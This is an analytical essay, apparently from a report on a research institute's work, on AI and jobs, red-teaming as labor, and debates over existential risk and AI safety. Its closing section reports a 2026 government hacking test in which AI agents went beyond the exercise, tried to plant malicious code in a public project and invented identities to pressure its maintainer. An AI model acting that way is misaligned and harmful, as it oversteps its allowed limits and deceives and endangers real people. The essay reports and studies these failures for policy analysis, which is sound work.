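Three studies are relevant to part of this research. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible drop in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced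 hiring, according to Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

Nguyen and Mateescu wrote that mass unemployment had failed to materialize, which is still true in all three countries. They also wrote that where generative AI had led to job cuts, junior workers had often borne most of them. The American and French results fit that claim fairly well. The Canadian result is a reason for caution, because hiring of young people there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain at least part of the decline.

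These studies can't test the rest of Nguyen and Mateescu's argument, because a copywriter who now corrects a machine's drafts for less money still counts as employed, as does a call center worker who has to follow a script. To test the claim about value, researchers would need pay and hours for the same work before and after an employer adopted AI. To test the claim about control, they would need to ask a representative sample of workers how closely software directs them. Nguyen and Mateescu also expected, based largely on figures from Hollywood, that the loss of junior jobs would hit women and people of color hardest. Overall numbers for young people can't show whether that has happened.

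*The Constant Boss* described data as a means of managing workers, and by November 2026 Nguyen was also writing about data as a product that workers make and others sell. *Robotics Is Coming for Workers' Data. It's Time for a National Response* (McCullough, Newman and Nguyen, 2026) describes a market in video of people doing their jobs. Robot developers need to know how a person lifts, pours and squeezes, and the internet has too little first-person footage of this. So companies are recruiting garment workers in India and plumbers and barbers in the United States to record themselves, and DoorDash pays its couriers for videos of tasks.

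The three authors cite research by the AI company Anthropic that found robots to be a cost-effective substitute for people in only 0.3% of job tasks, so the idea that workers are contributing to their own "potential displacement" is speculative for now. The authors have better evidence about present conditions, including that pay often falls as more people sign up. Consent also cannot fully justify the arrangement, because a plumber who sells footage of a repair gets paid for it, but the robot, if it ever works, will compete with plumbers who never agreed to take part.

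### Red-teaming, and who decides what counts as a failure

Generative AI also depends on red-teamers, people who test a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) treats this testing as a form of labor, done by particular people in particular institutions, and points out that the public knows very little about how they do it.

The institute took up red-teaming as a policy question in October 2023 with *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023), which argued that red-teaming cannot replace wider accountability. Red teams look for ways a system fails to work as intended, so that its developers can fix them. This leaves out the other half of the specification dilemma, the harm that systems do when they work as intended. For example, a red team could test whether call center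 software ever suggests an insulting reply, but it would have no reason to report that the software takes away workers' discretion, because the employer bought it to do that.

At the end of that month, Biden's executive order on AI required developers of powerful models to share their red-teaming results with the government. Siegel Family Endowment's *Ranjit Singh reflects on the possibilities and limits of red-teaming* calls the brief influential, but the endowment funds Singh's fellowship and helped pay for AIMLab, so it is not a neutral source.

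In February 2025, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues published a longer study, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, for which they interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2023, members of the public competed to make models from eight developers fail in 21 ways, including factual errors and bias. For the AI Democracy Projects, election officials and other experts compared the answers of five models to questions about voting. The third event, in Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined red-teaming with practical uses of AI in Black communities.

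The researchers had ties to the testing efforts they studied. They conducted the study with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that had helped host the DEF CON event, and Alondra Nelson, a former member of the institute's board, cowrote an account of how the AI Democracy Projects tested the models. These ties probably gave the researchers better access but less distance from their subject. The study also sampled only people who had chosen to do red-teaming or attend an event, so it is evidence of how practitioners think but not of what the wider public wants from AI testing.

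Singh and colleagues describe most red-teaming of generative AI as four steps: gathering a group of critical thinkers, giving them access to the system, asking them to provoke bad behavior, and analyzing the results to fix the system and test later ones. The third step has mostly come to mean prompting the system, by hand or automatically, which can't reveal problems such as a manager overruling an engineer who wanted to delay a release. Red teams in the military and in computer security look at much more, including the habits of the organization they are testing. The researchers want AI testers to do the same, because routine practices inside organizations have contributed to disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

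They also found that the public gets to test only finished systems. By then a company has already decided what to build and for whom, and participants can only help it improve the product. *Experimental Publics*, a later paper, distinguishes this instrumental feedback from deliberative feedback.

When Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its models in 2022, it let them judge for themselves what was harmful. Organizers usually have more say in what counts as a failure, and a high attack success rate means little until someone has decided that. Oguine and Badillo-Urquiola (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. They note that most research concentrates on benchmarks and attack success rates, and neglects how people create the datasets.

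In February 2024, Google's Gemini model produced images of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era because Google had set the system to quietly add terms for diversity to users' requests. Google made the change to stop Gemini from showing every chief executive as a white man. A tester checking pictures of executives for racial bias could have approved the change, but one checking for historical accuracy would have rejected it.

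Singh and colleagues want to let many more people take part in such decisions, starting from ordinary people's experience of harm. They expect participants to disagree and, following the philosopher John Dewey, think democracy works by bringing conflicts into the open. This is reasonable but incomplete. A company still has to release a model that behaves in a particular way, and the researchers have no procedure for choosing when the people they consult want opposite things.

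There is also a strong case for expert technical testing, which wider participation does not replace. A few dozen volunteers can see very little of a model's almost unlimited range of outputs in an afternoon. Google DeepMind showed in February 2022 that one language model could write test cases for another, so testers can run thousands of them and repeat them on every new version. This gives a failure rate for a known set of prompts, which interviews cannot provide. Some dangers also need specialists to assess them. Most people could not tell whether a chatbot's advice on growing a virus would work, and trying it at a public event would be unwise.

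Experts, too, can miss risks. In AIMLab's chatbot pilots, it was the workshop participants who pointed out that an abuser might check a survivor's phone. The rate of harm in the world depends not only on how often a model fails a test but also on how often people ask such questions and what they do with the answers. Developers hold most of the records that could help establish that rate.

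## The institute's position on existential risk and AI safety

People at the institute have often criticized a community that worries about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Expert testing for dangerous capabilities is a major concern of this community. In policy debates, "AI safety" often means this community and its work, though the term can cover any effort to prevent serious harm from AI.

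On December 6, 2023, Haven set out her position at a US Senate forum called "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", the eighth in a series in which senators heard from outside experts. In the *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she argued that addressing the theoretical risks of AI begins with addressing the harm it does now.

### Haven's case to the Senate

Haven wrote that doomsday scenarios are "by definition, unprovable and unfalsifiable". She saw no empirical evidence for focusing "primarily" on a superintelligence that escapes human control, or on a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure. She argued that the politicians who tried to prevent nuclear war had seen what nuclear weapons do to people. Congress had no comparable evidence for these AI scenarios, but it did have evidence of biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions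 about benefits, and civil rights abuses in policing. She added that most Americans were concerned about such problems.

Haven wrote that "a possible doomsday situation is, to be sure, a risk." She thought it important to take this into account as one risk on a spectrum, but she objected to putting it first.

A bare prediction that AI will someday end humanity is "unfalsifiable," but it depends on smaller claims that researchers can test, such as that a model can break into a computer or will deceive people to finish a task. Haven herself cited tests of whether generative AI could help create poisons and bioweapons, and she thought researchers had learned something from them about how a model might become an existential threat. The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the Franck Report warned of a nuclear arms race in June 1945, a month before the first test explosion.

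She next argued that laws against present harms would build the powers also needed to address future risks. She wanted Congress to give legal force to principles like those in the Blueprint, and to mandate testing, evaluation and reporting. If developers had to disclose their training data, for instance, policymakers could identify what to leave out to keep a model from producing instructions for chemical weapons. She also wanted people to have the option to refuse a system or stop using it. An agency could then abandon software that wrongly denies people housing, and Haven called the same option "irreplaceable" for anyone worried about an existential threat.

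This is her most useful argument, because a senator who doubts that AI will threaten humanity could still vote for such a law. But it works only if Congress writes the testing duties broadly. An auditor who checks hiring software for race and gender bias, as New York City requires, learns nothing about whether a model can attack a power grid. Refusal also assumes that people will still be able to turn the system off, which the existential risk community doubts.

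Her last argument was about alignment, which usually means making an AI system behave as its developer intended. She argued that a system can be perfectly aligned with a malign government's aims, or with a company's profits at the public's expense, and that better engineering will not change that. She wrote that humanity has no single "best outcome" to align with. She wanted Congress to make developers consult communities from a system's design to its retirement, even if that sometimes meant putting public input ahead of their business interests.

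She was right that engineers cannot settle whose values a system should serve. But a public that agrees on its goals gains little if nobody can make the system follow them, and she did not discuss this problem.

### Chen's warning about the word "safety"

Three weeks before the forum, the institute's policy director had been much less enthusiastic about testing. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, responded to a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris broadened "AI safety" to cover everything from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. He thought this was smart politics but could turn questions about power into questions of administration.

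Chen took his example from *The First Civil Right*, by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration promised to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence", chiefly by white mobs. In Murakawa's account, the phrase made lawful violence by the state look legitimate. Reformers ended up modernizing the police and arguing over whether officers followed procedure, while prisons grew. Chen feared that critics of AI would likewise lose the chance to challenge how companies extract data and weaken workers, and would be left with "a routine of technical auditing, evaluation, and risk mitigation".

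Haven then asked Congress to mandate much the same routine. The two positions are compatible in principle, since Chen agreed that AI should be safe and had asked the White House a few months earlier for tests as well as bans, and Haven wanted refusal and public participation alongside testing. But a government can grant the tests and leave out the rest. The institute's own field trials give Chen some support, because the company behind the psychic chatbot used its assessment as free user testing.

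Chen's historical example shows that this can happen but not that it usually does. Aircraft and medicines also go through elaborate testing bureaucracies, and their regulators do keep products off the market.

Chen mentioned a consortium that the US government had just launched as one sign of the new fashion for safety. In February 2024 NIST (2024) listed Data & Society among the first members of that body, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Palantir, the Center for AI Safety and the AFL-CIO's technology institute. Joining doesn't contradict Chen's essay, since a member can argue for a wider idea of safety from inside, but it did make Data & Society part of the bureaucracy he had warned about. The list doesn't show what Data & Society did in the consortium.

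In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI. Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay, and the announcement does not list those who did. Chen had worried that the language of safety would crowd out harder questions about power, but he would probably not have welcomed the government dropping that language to promote the technology instead.

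### The sociotechnical alternative

The institute published two policy briefs in May 2024 that explain what it wanted in place of a purely technical idea of safety. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf trace the word "sociotechnical" to a British coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had bought large new machines that should have raised output, but discontented miners slowed down and wiped out the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute found that the miners had worked in small, stable teams, each with its own tunnel and paid by the weight of its coal. The machines broke up these teams and combined their coal into a single total that obscured each team's contribution, a problem an engineer could not have found by inspecting the machines alone.

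Chen and Metcalf say technical fixes are necessary for safe AI, and they include "catastrophic injury to humanity" among the possible harms. They object that a purely technical approach makes developers responsible for the product but not for what happens once people use it.

A companion sheet, *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, partly resolves the tension between Haven's statement and Chen's essay. It recommends ongoing evaluation of AI in real use. But it also recommends that organizations stop using AI that does not demonstrably work, and that governments ban AI where the stakes are too high "regardless of technical accuracy", such as in decisions about public benefits and criminal justice. The ban is hard to defend in that form. Human caseworkers also make mistakes, and if a system made far fewer, a ban would leave more people wrongly without benefits. The sheet's call for a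 human appeal when an algorithm fails is easier to support.

In the other brief, *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Oduro and Kneese ask federal agencies to hire people from the humanities and social sciences without also requiring technical skills. They also ask the US AI Safety Institute to give those fields' methods priority alongside technical ones. Data & Society employs many social scientists, so it has an obvious interest in this advice. Still, Oduro and Kneese have a good example in two fatal crashes during public tests of self-driving vehicles. Investigators concluded that the vehicles had suitable safety features but that the operators rarely used them or hesitated to, a problem that a test of the software alone would have missed.

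On July 24, 2024, the institute followed the briefs with a reading list, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*. Four of its ten entries come from the institute or people connected with it: an article cowritten by Alondra Nelson, findings by the federal committee on which Haven served, a paper cowritten by danah boyd, and the two briefs, which share an entry. The list includes no argument for putting existential risk first.

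The entry most relevant to the dispute is *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, which Chen had also cited. They study AI safety as a community of people rather than as an idea. They connect it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The community grew through career advice, online forums, forecasting, prize competitions and media work as well as research. According to the institute's summary, all this serves to create "a monopoly on the global discussion about AI".

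That claim is too strong. The institute's side was also influential: the federal rules of March 2024 drew heavily on the Blueprint, and it had its own network of fellowships and foundation grants. The study helps explain how a set of ideas spread through universities, companies and governments, but it cannot establish whether they are true.

### Two replies from the same forum

Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In the *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he reported telling senators that general AI systems would be different and that "the same playbook" of the last fifty years would not work.

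Bourgon argued that older systems did one thing, such as play chess, while newer ones can do many. When people automate a mental task, machines generally soon do it better than any human, and he expected the same for science, persuasion and the pursuit of power. Developers, he said, grow these systems through training more than they design them, and cannot explain the systems' behavior. He argued that if a more capable system's goals conflict with people's, people will probably lose, just as humans have driven other species to extinction without hostility toward them. He accepted that the AI of 2023 posed no existential threat.

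Bourgon's main disagreement with Haven was about whether society will get a chance to learn from its mistakes. Haven wanted to start with known harms and develop protections as new risks appeared. That works for a biased hiring tool, because people can notice the bias and change the tool or the law, but it fails if the first serious mistake leaves nobody able to correct it. Bourgon therefore wanted countries to agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly accepted that it was safe, and to enforce the agreement by controlling advanced computer chips.

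Yet Bourgon's interim proposals overlap with Haven's. He wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the government, and he wanted Congress to clarify when they are liable for damage. Chen repeated in his essay the charge that people who warn of extinction are distracting the public from their business stake in AI. Bourgon's proposals make him a poor fit for that charge, since an AI company would have little reason to ask for a ban on its most ambitious product. But he was too confident in calling extinction "the most likely outcome" of building such systems before solving alignment, because comparisons with chess and extinct species cannot show how likely it is.

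Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted developers to prove to regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of medicines and aircraft must. In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he proposed starting with "red lines" that no system may cross, such as breaking into other computers, revealing classified information, or defaming real people. He said he did not want anyone to neglect present harms such as biased decisions, disinformation and lost jobs.

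Haven described artificial general intelligence as a "sentient superintelligence", which reflects a common confusion that Russell also warned against. Russell considers sentience irrelevant, because a chess player loses to a program that plays better whether or not the program feels anything. Haven's doubts about sentient machines therefore do not address his worry about how competent machines could become.

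Because forecasting is difficult, Haven wanted to concentrate on the present, while Russell thought it much better to be ready early than too late. Russell has the better argument if the harm could be irreversible. But his rule would have been far more drastic than his comparison with medicines suggests. In 2023 no developer could have proved that a chatbot would never defame anyone, so a strict version of the rule would have taken ChatGPT off the market.

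### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Haven told senators that speculative scenarios "should not distract Congress" from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, that tested whether such scenarios distract the public.

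Some participants saw five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated AI's risks and benefits. The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

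Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. This supports Haven's claim about the public's concerns, but the main result counts against the fear that discussing existential risk distracts people from present harms.

The experiments could not test the fear that matters most for her argument, because survey participants can rate every risk highly, while Senate committees have limited time and foundations have limited money. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of lobbying. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, likewise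 treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

A study of those effects would have to separate the influence of talk about existential risk from that of ChatGPT. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT could have caused the surges in both AI investment and worry about extinction, in which case the worry need not have fed the hype. The Senate's program is slight evidence against distraction, since the doomsday session came after the ones on work, elections and privacy, though hearing about a harm doesn't necessarily lead to legislation against it.

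AI ethics and AI safety researchers seem to be moving closer together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers came from two conferences, including the one where the institute's researchers presented their work on impact assessment. Algorithmic management and the lack of recourse against automated decisions appeared almost entirely in the ethics papers, while AI that improves itself appeared almost entirely in the safety papers. Researchers on both sides worried about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

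The language of the two fields had also grown more alike, mostly because safety papers had become more like ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent change by making all scientific prose sound the same. Their comparison also can't show whether the two groups cooperate or compete for the same grants. But the shared subjects fit Haven's view that some of the same safeguards would serve both.

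### What a test incident revealed in 2026

Haven's remark about machines that attack infrastructure was reasonable in 2023, but later events have undermined it. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which AI agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organizations. The agent in nine of those runs was Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

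In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs it had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could not succeed without going out of bounds. These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often released models do such things. But they don't fully explain it, because the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

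In October AISI (2026) published a follow-up on how alignment failures had contributed. For the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), researchers recreated the exercise in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. In September AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

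This evidence most weakens Haven's argument that extreme scenarios are untestable and lack empirical support. No AI system attacked a power grid in these tests, and none came close to threatening humanity. But AISI observed an AI system looking for a way into real software and deceiving people to get there, and its researchers could reproduce and study the behavior. Congress still has to judge how much attention such risks deserve, but it can now draw on test results as well as thought experiments.

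Her argument for building on present protections holds up in part. A person doing ordinary code review stopped the attack. AISI traced the behavior to a badly specified task, open internet access, and a lack of monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, an explanation that would fit in one of the institute's sociotechnical briefs. But it took a specialist hacking test to reveal the behavior, and that test put outsiders at risk. A law that requires more testing would also have to require secure places to do it, and Congress would be unlikely to think of that if it had only biased hiring software in mind.

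The incident does not affect her argument about values. Mythos 5 failed at alignment in the narrow sense, because it did not stay within the limits people intended. Even if engineers fix that, someone will still have to decide what the limits are.
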